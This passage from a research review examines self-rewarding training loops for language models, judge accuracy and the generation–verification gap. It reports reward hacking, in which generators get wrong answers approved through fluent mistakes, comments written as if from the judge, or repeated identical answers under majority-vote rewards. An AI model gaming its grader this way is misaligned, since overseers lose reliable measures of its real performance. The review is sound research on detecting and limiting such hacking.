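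Zhou concludes that this dependence, known as anchoring, causes the false approvals. But the experiment changed two things at once. The judge had to commit to an answer early, and it no longer chose its verdict, which followed automatically from the match. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gives some separate support for Zhou's explanation. In the case tested, neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the influence of an earlier score that the judge could see. This support is indirect because the judge was influenced by a score rather than a proposed solution.

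The method worked so well partly because the judge solved 93% of the problems, while the generator, which had to answer without reasoning, solved about 20%. In an ordinary loop both roles can reason, and the judge is likely to struggle with the same problems as the generator. In the programming experiment, committing first reduced the gap from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8B judge but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Lin, Wei and colleagues found the same kind of threshold when they gave judges their own earlier answers as a reference.

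A related method hides the generator's answer completely until the judge has solved the problem. Zhou used this method to set the training reward, and across three runs the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but accuracy still stayed flat. Both methods also need final answers that a program can compare, so they don't suit most open-ended requests.

### Does the judge's skill matter, or its lead over the generator?

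Zhou's judge and generator shared weights, so the experiment can't show whether a judge is harder to fool because it is good at judging or because it is better than the generator. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations using frozen judges. If judging skill explains the resistance, a mediocre judge should be easy for any generator to fool. If the judge's lead over the generator explains it, the same judge should be hard to fool when the generator is weak.

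Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 generators, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The smaller one trained against seven judges, one at a time, and the larger one against five, with two to four runs for each of the 12 pairings. The judges came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families and read the problem and the full solution, but not the correct answer. The design is "crossed" because some pairings have judges with a similar lead over the generator but different levels of skill.

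Wang measured three things:

- Skill is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, before training (a measure known as AUC).
- The lead compares this skill with the generator's accuracy. To put both on an open-ended scale, Wang converts each to log-odds, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and subtracts.
- The depth of hacking is how much of the room for false approval the generator has used up. If $f_0$ is the judge's initial acceptance of wrong answers and $f$ its later acceptance, the depth is $(f - f_0)/(1 - f_0)$.

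A judge that accepts 20% of wrong answers at first and 60% later has a depth of 0.5, because its acceptance rate has risen by 40 of a possible 80 points. Wang measured speed as the number of training steps until the depth first reached 0.5 and stayed there briefly.

Wang picked out two comparisons in advance. In each, the pairing with the larger lead had the less skilled judge.

| | Comparison 1: 0.5B generator, 3B judge | Comparison 1: 1.5B generator, 7B judge | Comparison 2: 0.5B generator, 1.5B judge | Comparison 2: 1.5B generator, 3B judge |
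|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's lead | 2.40 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 0.99 |
| Judge's skill | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Steps to a depth of 0.5 | 26 | 90 | 19 | 37 |
| Average depth, steps 101–150 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Approval of test answers, start to step 150 | 57% → 91% | 66% → 78% | 68% → 100% | 69% → 90% |
| Accuracy on test problems, start to step 150 | 33% → 25% | 61% → 61% | 33% → 9% | 61% → 59% |

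Both comparisons count against the lead. The judges with more of it gave way sooner and more completely.

Better judges tended to be fooled less deeply. Across all 12 pairings, the rank correlation between depth and the judge's skill was −0.69. Within each family, the larger judge also had a lower depth, but size predicted depth poorly across families. With the 0.5B generator, depth was 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

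The mistakes that fooled the judges were fluent, as in Zhou's experiment. The 7B Qwen judge accepted one answer in which the generator correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41.

#### What 12 pairings can't settle

The correlation of −0.69 has a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Depth had a weaker correlation with the lead, at −0.30, with an interval from −0.80 to 0.34. The interval for the difference between the two correlations reaches zero, so these results don't establish that skill matters and the lead doesn't. For speed, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

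For a given generator, the lead is the judge's skill in log-odds minus a constant, so ranking judges by lead gives the same order as ranking them by skill. Only comparisons between generators can distinguish lead from skill, and the design included just two generators. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because they treat the pairings as independent, even though many share a judge or a generator.

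Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its generator, a 1.5B model that fooled it almost completely. But this judge was nearly as good at solving the problems as the generator (58.5% against 61%), and a larger judge of similar skill was fooled about as thoroughly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the model they grade. All the judges also had to answer yes or no immediately, without reasoning first.

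#### A control with the correct answers

Under the judges' rewards, no pairing's average accuracy on test problems rose by more than 4 points at any stage. To see whether the generators could have learned more, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The 1.5B generator gained 5.4 points, with an interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so the judges' rewards had probably limited its gains. The 0.5B generator gained 2.2 points, with an interval that included zero. Its accuracy might have stayed flat under any reward in so short a run, though training with a poor judge did lower it from 33% to 9%.

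### When the judge is the weaker party

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, writing that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy" (their word for the generator). The question matters for future systems because developers may have to rely on older models or people to judge a model that is more capable than they are.

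Kenton's team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class generator on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. By then it was filling its solutions with comments written as if they came from the judge. Such comments appeared in about 90% of cases less than a third of the way through training. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

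The team then weakened the judge further by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, and hacking appeared sooner. This result fits the team's view, but it fits Wang's equally well, because the change reduced both the judge's skill and its skill relative to the generator's. A test could separate the two views by keeping the judge the same and varying the generator's ability from well below the judge's to well above it.

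The team addressed this with debate. A critic, which is the same model as the generator, writes a short argument against each solution, and the judge reads both before deciding. The critic gains whatever reward the generator loses. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers.

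Some of the added stability may have come from slower training, since the team cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate and used only half of each batch to train solutions. But slower training does not obviously explain the higher peak. Debate also created a new problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote at great length and won almost every time, so the team had to limit critiques to 150 words.

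Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped a weak judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge's general ability did not predict where debate would help.

### Cases where approval was a good guide

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the *RLSR* paper, reports much better results. The paper calls the method self-judging, but the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B.

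Their first task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The team tried four grading prompts. With three of them, the generator found ways to get wrong answers accepted, and the judge's reward diverged from the true reward. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, performance improved by about 20%, the same as when a program checked the answers. A model's judgments can therefore be good enough to replace a formal check, but the team still needed the formal check to find out which of the four prompts was safe.

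The results were similar in calculus. On simple integration problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, yet the generator kept improving. The team then had the model write its own practice problems for the MIT Integration Bee, a student contest. Its score levelled off at 43%, an 8% improvement on the base model.

In one of their experiments, GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the contest problems, judged a generator that scored 50%. The generator rose to 67% and was still improving when the team stopped because of the cost. A judge can therefore be worse at solving problems than the generator and still help it improve, at least where checking is easier than solving. For example, anyone who can differentiate can check a proposed integral. The scores come from a qualifying exam with only 20 problems, but a 17-point rise is still large.

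The way these judges worked may also have protected them. Simonds and colleagues showed the judge only the text inside the answer tags, without any surrounding explanation, which left the generator fewer ways to persuade it.

| Study | Judge | What the judge read | Correctness during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | The model itself | Answer and working | Flat |
| Wang | Frozen, a separate model | Answer and working | Flat or falling |
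| Kenton and colleagues | Frozen, a separate and smaller model | Answer and working, plus a critique in debate | Rose, then fell; held up better with debate |
| Simonds and colleagues | Frozen, a copy of the starting model or GPT-4o | Answer only | Rose |

#### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges that reason at length might be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests with no answer key. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. They then froze each judge and used it to train a generator.

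Generators trained with judges that didn't reason eventually got nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge fell. This happened at every judge size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, though with larger judges the reference scores peaked higher and fell later. Generators trained with reasoning judges eventually scored highly with the reference judge too.

When the team read the outputs, they found that the generators had learned to earn those high scores in a way that had little to do with answering well. The method worked on both the reference judge and GPT-4.1, which graded a separate benchmark.

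A possible explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the reference judge's weaknesses, since they were trained on its written reasoning as well as its scores. When the team trained reasoning judges without that material, the generators fooled them but could not get high scores from the reference judge. Chen, Zhu and Zheng warn about such weaknesses shared by a judge and an outside grader.

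The usual tests of a judge did not reveal the problem. After training, a 14B judge that didn't reason scored 87.8 for agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect agreement, and a 4B judge that did reason scored 85.9. Despite these similar scores, the two judges led to opposite results in use, as measured by the reference judge's scores.

### Which mistakes a generator can exploit

Part of the conflict between these results comes from treating all judging errors alike. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs.

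If the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the average reward is $f$ for a wrong answer and $t$ for a correct one. Methods that compare answers to the same problem cancel out any reward the answers share, so the model learns only from the difference, $t - f$, which is the judge's discrimination. Simonds and colleagues' integration judge erred on about 10% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its discrimination was about 0.8. Random errors at that rate would slow learning only slightly, and even much higher rates need not stop it. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a 7B model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct.

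Systematic errors are more dangerous because the generator can learn to trigger them. In another of the studies, a deliberate flaw that rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A judge's initial discrimination can therefore be misleading, because it reflects the judge's errors on the generator's current answers, which training changes. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that how often a generator already made a given error, multiplied by how often a frozen judge accepted it, predicted exploitation better than the judge's overall accuracy did.

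A pattern must also apply to new questions to raise approval generally. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained 7B and 8B models with frozen judges to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. On the training questions, a judge rewarded its own generator's wrong answers 34 points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points, because the generators had memorized which wrong facts their judges would accept, and those facts didn't apply to the new questions.

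The form of an answer carried over much more easily. When a judge rewarded long answers, the generator also wrote long answers to new questions in all eight runs. This difference may explain why the false approvals in mathematics spread to problems the generators had never seen, since a convincing layout for a calculation can be used on almost any problem.

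## What is the generation–verification gap, and does it close as the loop runs?

The generation–verification gap is how much a model's answers improve when it selects among them using its own judgments. It measures fairly directly whether a judge can make another round of training useful. In *Mind the Gap*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models repeatedly on their own selected answers and found that the gap fell almost to zero within two to four rounds. It doesn't mathematically have to close so soon, because a generator can keep improving under a judge that never gets better, as long as the judge can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones among the generator's new answers.

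### Definition

Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that a generator $f$ writes. A judge $g$ scores the answers to each prompt, and a rule turns each score into a weight, such as 1 for answers above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Let $f_g$ be the generator's answers after this weighting. The gap is

$$
\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).
$$

If 53% of a model's answers are correct, and 57% of those it keeps after judging them are correct, the generation–verification gap is 4 percentage points. The gap is defined the same way when one model judges another's answers.

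A gap of 4 points means more for a generator that is already 90% correct than for one that is 50% correct. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each prompt $x$ by the room for improvement there:

$$
\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{J_x(f_g) - J_x(f)}{U_{\max} - J_x(f)}.
$$

Here $J_x$ is the average quality on prompt $x$ and $U_{\max}$ is the highest possible quality. Going from 90% to 94% closes 40% of the remaining distance, while going from 50% to 54% closes 8%.

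The gap is how much a round could improve the generator, but the generator still has to be trained to match the selected answers. If the new model's average quality falls short of theirs by at most $\varepsilon$, the round improves quality by at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$.

### The simplest case

Suppose a generator is right with probability $p$, and its judge accepts right answers at rate $T$ and wrong ones at rate $F$. Then a share $pT$ of all answers is right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)F$ is wrong and accepted. The accuracy among accepted answers is $pT$ divided by the sum of the two. Subtracting $p$ gives the gap:

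$$
\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-p)(T-F)}{pT+(1-p)F}.
$$

The judge's discrimination, $T-F$, determines whether the gap is positive. Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, the gap is zero when the answers are all right or all wrong, however good the judge is.

Suppose 40% of the generator's answers are right ($p = 0.40$), and the judge accepts 80% of right answers ($T = 0.8$) and 40% of wrong ones ($F = 0.4$). Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 32 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so accuracy among accepted answers is 0.57. If training brings the generator to that level and the judge's rates hold, accuracy among accepted answers rises to 0.73 in the next round. If $F$ has instead risen to 0.8 on the new answers, the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and accuracy stays at 0.57.

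Later rounds are easier to follow in odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. Each round multiplies the odds by $T/F$:

$$
\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{T}{F}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.
$$

The table applies this rule four times, starting from 40% accuracy. $T$ stays at 0.8 throughout, and $F$ is 0.4 in the first round.

| What happens to $F$ after round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
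|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.4 | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| Rises by 0.1 each round | 57% | 68% | 74% | 76% |
| Jumps to 0.8 | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Jumps to 0.9 | 57% | 54% | 51% | 48% |

In the first row, the generator more than doubles its accuracy while the judge doesn't improve at all, so the judge need not improve as fast as the generator. But the judge must keep accepting right answers more often than wrong ones among the generator's new answers, and Zhou's judge was barely doing that after two rounds.

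The first row also shows that a shrinking gap doesn't prove that the judge is failing. The absolute gap falls from 17 points to 16, 11 and then 7 only because fewer wrong answers remain. The relative gap rises over the same rounds, from 29% to 46%.

#### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that every question is equally hard. Suppose a generator gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 50%, and using the judge to select among its answers to each question raises that to only 56%. With the same judge, a generator that is right half the time on every question would reach 67%. Selection helps the first generator less because its answers to each question are nearly all right or nearly all wrong, so the judge has fewer chances to pick a right answer over a wrong one.

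The formula also assumes that training reproduces the accepted answers exactly. Methods such as DPO and reinforcement learning also learn from rejected answers, so the size of their gains will differ, but the sign of $T-F$ still matters. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses reinforcement learning with a faulty judge and finds that wrong answers die out when $T$ exceeds $F$ and take over when $F$ exceeds $T$. When the two are equal, training pushes in neither direction. A high $T$ alone did not ensure useful rewards in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), where a 4-billion-parameter judge of computer programs had a slightly higher $T$ than the alternative but was less accurate overall.

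The assumption most likely to fail is that $T$ and $F$ are the same for all right answers and all wrong ones. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with deliberately faulty rewards on a fairly simple task. Some patterns of error only delayed learning, while others stopped it early or made it collapse, and $T-F$ predicted the outcome poorly.

### Which models and tasks have a gap?

Song and colleagues measured the gap in seven families of Qwen, Llama and Yi models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used base models, which have not been trained further as assistants, because assistant models may already have learned from their own judgments. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged every answer once.

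They compared several ways of judging. In one, the model immediately labels an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and its probability for "Correct" is the score. In another, it writes a short justification before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten. The table shows results for one model family on GSM8K. With the direct label, they kept the top-scoring fifth of answers to each question.

| Qwen-1.5 model | Accuracy | Gap, verdict after reasoning | Relative gap, verdict after reasoning | Gap, direct label |
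|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 11.3% | 0.0 points | 0.0% | −1.4 points |
| 1.8B | 32.8% | 1.6 points | 4.5% | 2.7 points |
| 4B | 50.2% | 2.4 points | 8.2% | 4.6 points |
| 7B | 53.2% | 4.1 points | 14.1% | 7.4 points |
| 14B | 63.9% | 1.8 points | 7.8% | −5.6 points |
| 32B | 70.3% | 3.1 points | 15.3% | −2.0 points |
| 72B | 74.6% | 3.6 points | 21.8% | 4.8 points |

With written reasoning, the gaps are positive but small for all except the smallest model. Llama 2 70B, the model behind the first self-rewarding loop, had a similar gap of 4.0 points. Selecting by a model's own verdicts evidently helps, but not much in any one round.

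The relative gap tends to grow with the compute used to pretrain a model. Song and colleagues describe this growth as steady when the judging method is suitable, though the 14B model is an exception and the pattern was unreliable in models trained as assistants. The gap also depends heavily on the judging method. Selecting answers by the 14B model's direct labels lowered their quality, while selecting the same kind of answers by its reasoned verdicts raised it.

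The team concludes that small models cannot improve themselves. Their results support this for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, but less clearly for two other models they name as examples. With direct labels, Qwen-2 0.5B had a gap of up to 4.6 points and Llama 2 7B had one of up to 2.3. The gaps for these two models were close to zero only with written reasoning.

When models judged one another's answers, the gap for a given generator grew with the judge's size. It shrank as the generator got larger and the judge stayed the same, presumably because stronger models make subtler mistakes. This suggests that a frozen judge will become less useful as its generator improves, although the experiment compared different models rather than following one model through training.

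#### Puzzles that are easy to check

A problem may be easy to check in principle and still be too hard for a given model to check. Sudoku should suit self-improvement because checking a finished grid takes far less work than solving one, but only some models improved when Song and colleagues tested them on 288 4 × 4 puzzles. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and selecting answers by its own verdicts added 17.0 points. Llama 3.1 70B solved 1.7% and gained 5.5 points, while Llama 3 70B lost 0.8 points and Qwen-2 7B gained nothing. The team suspects that the models' training text contains plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku.

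#### Facts

Every model's gap was below one point on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% correctly, and selection added at most 0.3 points. Song and colleagues think a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so asking it to check its answer reveals nothing new.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, did find a gap for facts. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that doesn't exist, using ten paraphrases of each. The models learned to recognize a fact before they could produce it. With more training, most learned to do both and the gap closed. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern. Both could confirm some old basketball scores and share prices that they couldn't recall. Recall caught up with recognition for more recent events, which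 more web pages cover.

The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Davidson and colleagues gave the model true and false statements, so the right answer was available even if the model would never have written it. A self-rewarding loop can select only from what the generator writes. If the generator never writes the right answer, $p$ is zero and so is the gap, however well the model would recognize that answer.

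Their experiments also show that a gap can close for a good reason, when generation catches up with judging. Further training on unrelated facts reopened the gap, because the models lost the ability to produce a fact before they lost the ability to recognize it. Generation can therefore be more fragile than judging, though this training did not use the models' own verdicts.

Changing a fact caused a different problem. After training on a new answer, the models produced it reliably, but they accepted both it and the old answer as correct. Such a judge has $T$ and $F$ both near 1 for the changed fact, so it can't help a generator that sometimes gives the outdated answer.

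Factual answers can be checked against known ones. Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual and computational gaps from aesthetic ones, where a model may recognize better writing than it can produce but nobody can measure quality objectively. Much of what people ask of a chat model involves aesthetic judgment.

### What happens to the gap over repeated rounds?

Song and colleagues ran the loop on four Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters. In each round the model answered GSM8K questions, judged its answers with written reasoning, and trained on the ones it accepted. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. On the harder MATH problems, the gap took four rounds to fall that far. When the 7B model judged with direct labels instead, the gap was nearly gone after one round.

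In the first round, the 7B and 14B models improved by more than the gap. The team traced the excess to formatting, because training had taught the models to present their final answers as the benchmark required. Rising accuracy in a loop can therefore overstate what the judge contributed.

The gap closed much faster than the simple formula predicts for an unchanged judge. If all questions are alike, the 7B model's starting accuracy of 53.2% and gap of 4.1 points imply a $T/F$ of about 1.18. If that ratio stayed constant, the gap would remain above half a point until accuracy passed 96%, after about 20 rounds. Either the judge became worse at telling the new answers apart, or the answers to each question became more uniform.

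There is good evidence that the answers became more uniform. The team tracked pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a question is right. It rose from round to round for small $k$ but fell for large $k$. The models answered correctly more often on average, but could no longer solve some questions even occasionally.

To find the cause, Song and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7B model with other judges. The loss still occurred when they used the much larger Qwen-1.5 72B as a fixed judge, but not when they used the true answers to decide what to keep. Even a stronger judge accepts wrong answers to some questions, and training makes the generator produce those answers more often.

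An invented example shows how this could close the gap even if the judge never changes. Suppose the generator starts with a 40% chance of answering each question correctly. On 70% of questions, the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. On the other 30%, it tends to miss a common mistake, so it accepts 40% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. The odds of a right answer double each round on the first group and halve on the second.

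| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 48% | 55% | 61% | 70% |
| At least one right answer in 16 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% |

Accuracy stops rising at 70%, where the gap is zero, because the generator now gives the same kind of answer to each question every time. Training longer with the same judge cannot help. Switching to a better judge at this point could do little, because the samples now contain almost no right answers to the questions the generator still gets wrong. A judge's early mistakes in such a loop therefore do lasting damage.

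### How much further does an improving judge carry the loop?

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* describes the loop with a pair of equations. Let $U_s$ be the model's average uncertainty about the answers it gives, and $U_v$ its average uncertainty about the answers it selects after judging. Lower is better for both, and the gap is $G = U_s - U_v$. The paper assumes that

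$$
\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b.
$$

The driving force $E$ grows with the gap. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast the generator and the selected answers improve in response, and $k$ and $b$ are fitted to data. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the gap shrinks exponentially from its starting value $G_0$ towards $b/k$. That limit can be above zero, so a loop may stop improving while some gap remains.

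The equations also give the generator's total improvement:

$$
U_s(\text{start}) - U_s(\text{end}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(G_0 - \frac{b}{k}\right).
$$

If selection never improves, $\beta$ is zero and the generator gains only the part of the gap that can close. The generator gains twice that amount if selection improves half as fast as it does, and ten times that amount if selection improves nine tenths as fast. In this model, as in the simple formula, the loop can work even if the judge improves more slowly than the generator, but a slower judge limits how far the generator can improve.

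The researchers fitted the equations to ten rounds of training. For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the curves explained more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. Accuracy rose too, from 30.3% to 45.1% on MATH and from 73.4% to 88.5% on GSM8K, although these figures are for the training questions.

The good fit doesn't explain why the gap closes, because the paper assumes that the generator improves faster than selection. With $\beta$ above $\alpha$, the gap would grow without limit under the same equations. $U_v$ also doesn't measure judge accuracy. The method discards answers that the judge scores poorly, then picks the remaining answer with the lowest uncertainty relative to its length. If the model grew more confident in its wrong answers, both $U_s$ and $U_v$ would fall, which would count as progress under the equations. The equations also can't represent the decline in judging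 accuracy that the same paper found in Llama-3.2-3B.

To see what outside information adds, the researchers replaced some of the selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On MATH, this raised final accuracy by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, it made almost no difference to Phi-4-mini and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy by 0.8 points. DeepSeek-V3 scored 91.2% on GSM8K, not far above the 88.5% and 88.7% that the two models reached without its answers. As the equations predict, it made little difference whether the outside answers were added early, late or throughout.

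### Sharpening, or how a model could improve without new information

A model that trains only on its own answers and judgments can't gain new information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose how it can still improve. A model may rate an answer highly but rarely produce it, because finding the best-rated answer is hard, while rating a given answer is easy. Training can teach the model to produce its best-rated answers more often, which they call sharpening.

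For their proofs they use the simplest possible rating, the log-probability that the model assigns to an answer. In one method they analyse, the model writes $N$ answers to each prompt and trains on the most probable. Whether this works depends on how often the top-rated answer turns up. They measure that with a coverage coefficient,

$$
C = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \frac{1}{\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)},
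$$

where $\pi(y^*(x)\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to its own top-rated answer. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to $C$. If the top-rated answer has a probability of 1 in 20, a batch of 50 will include it 92% of the time. At 1 in 1,000, that falls to 5%.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, training on the most probable of 50 answers improved accuracy relative to the model's usual output. For Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. For Mistral-7B on MATH, it rose by 9% (±6). These results are encouraging but limited, because the researchers chose cases where selection without training had looked promising, and they report the best checkpoint of each run.

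In other cases, choosing from more answers made accuracy worse. Some models did so poorly on a task that their log-probabilities were a poor guide to correctness. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct had a different problem on GSM8K, where its most probable answers were short ones that skipped the reasoning. Sharpening moves a model towards the answers it rates highest, so the quality of those ratings limits the result.

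### Do the guarantees for self-rewarding cover correctness?

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* extends this theory to many rounds. It again uses the model's log-probability as the reward, but updates the reward along with the model. Its main quantity, $\kappa$, is the coverage coefficient of the current model. When $\kappa$ is 2, the model gives its most likely answer about half the time, and when $\kappa$ is near 1, it almost always does. The paper proves that $\kappa$ converges exponentially to a stable level, and concludes that repeated rounds can overcome a poor starting model.

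What the paper calls failure is a model giving its own favourite answer too rarely. After $T$ rounds with $n$ training pairs each, the share of prompts on which that favourite has a probability of at most $1-\delta$ is bounded, up to constants and logarithms, by

$$
\frac{S+I}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{where } S = \sqrt{1/c} \quad \text{and} \quad I = \sqrt{\kappa_0 \big/ \bigl(1+\sqrt{cn}\bigr)^{T-1}}.
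$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, not an acceptance rate. $\kappa_0$ depends on the starting model, and $\gamma$ measures the smallest lead of a favourite answer over the runner-up. The constant $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the loop, including the first, gives to its favourite answer on any prompt.

This bound doesn't depend on whether the model's most probable answer is correct. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% to three possible answers to a question. The idealized update raises each probability to the same power, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With a power of 2, the probabilities change as follows.

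| | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| Second answer | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Third answer | 20% | 11% | 2% |
| $\kappa$ for this question | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if the first answer is correct, but falls from 30% to 11% if the second is. The guarantee is the same in both cases, so it can't tell us how accurate a judge is by an outside standard unless we assume that the model's most probable answers are usually right. It also doesn't cover judges that grade answers by following a prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop, because those grades can differ from the model's log-probabilities.

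Even if we accept the bound, it gives little reason to run many rounds. Since $c$ is the lowest probability on any prompt, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, so $I$ is never larger than $S$. For a given $c$, going from one round to infinitely many can at most halve the bound.

#### Testing confidence against correct answers

Experiments on problems with known answers show how much a model can improve when its own confidence serves as the reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 solutions to each problem and rewarded solutions with the most common final answer. At its best, this training roughly doubled the model's accuracy on three sets of competition problems. With two of the three training sets, it matched training on the true answers.

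On the hardest training set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. Identical answers agree perfectly, so this strategy earns the highest possible reward. The vote then accepts every answer, whether right or wrong.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, found the same rise and fall with five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. Their most stable settings delayed the collapse to about 1,000 steps. They also proved that training on majority votes converges on the answer that was most common at the start, as long as it stays the most common. They did not study judges like Yuan and colleagues'.

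To test whether rewarding a model's confidence corrects its mistakes, one study trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time. The model's main answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more certain of the answer it already had.

More encouragingly, when He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where its most confident answers were mostly wrong, it still learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. Training that strengthens a mistake on one problem can apparently help on another, where the model's confident answers are more often right.

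Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse. Training on fixed majority answers from the original model gave similar accuracy without the instability. Training only on the easiest third of the problems also worked, even when they used the model's agreement with itself to pick the easy ones. The third way was to stop training before the collapse, and known answers for 1% of the training problems were enough to find a stopping point close to the peak on every test.

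## Does a judge that is updated carry a loop further than a frozen one?

An updated judge carried the loop further in the most direct test so far. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) compared a ten-round loop that retrained its judge every round with a loop that kept the same judge frozen. The two improved together for about three rounds, then the loop with the frozen judge levelled off while the other kept improving. Even so, the frozen judge was enough to produce most of the total improvement. The judge was also a specialized reward model already trained on preference data, so the test did not involve a model judging itself.

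### How each kind of judge can fail

A frozen judge can improve the generator a great deal if it keeps accepting right answers more often than wrong ones, but it can't improve the generator further once the generator's answers differ only in ways the judge can't detect.

An updated judge could learn the new distinctions, but only if something tells it when it is wrong. Suppose a judge gives each answer a score and learns from pairs by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss,

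$$
-\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \text{score of chosen answer} - \text{score of rejected answer}.
$$

Training weights the update on each pair by $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. If the judge's own scores decide which answer counts as chosen, $\Delta$ is never negative, so training makes the judge more confident in every ranking it already gives. When it has ranked a pair wrongly by 2 points, the update has a weight of 0.12 and makes the error worse. If the correct order comes from another source, $\Delta$ is −2 for the same pair, and the update has a weight of 0.88 and reduces the error.

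Of the methods below, J-Zero gets that order from how the answers were made, and others get it from the judge's overall ranking of many answers, from when the model wrote them, or from human labels.

### How J-Zero trains its judge

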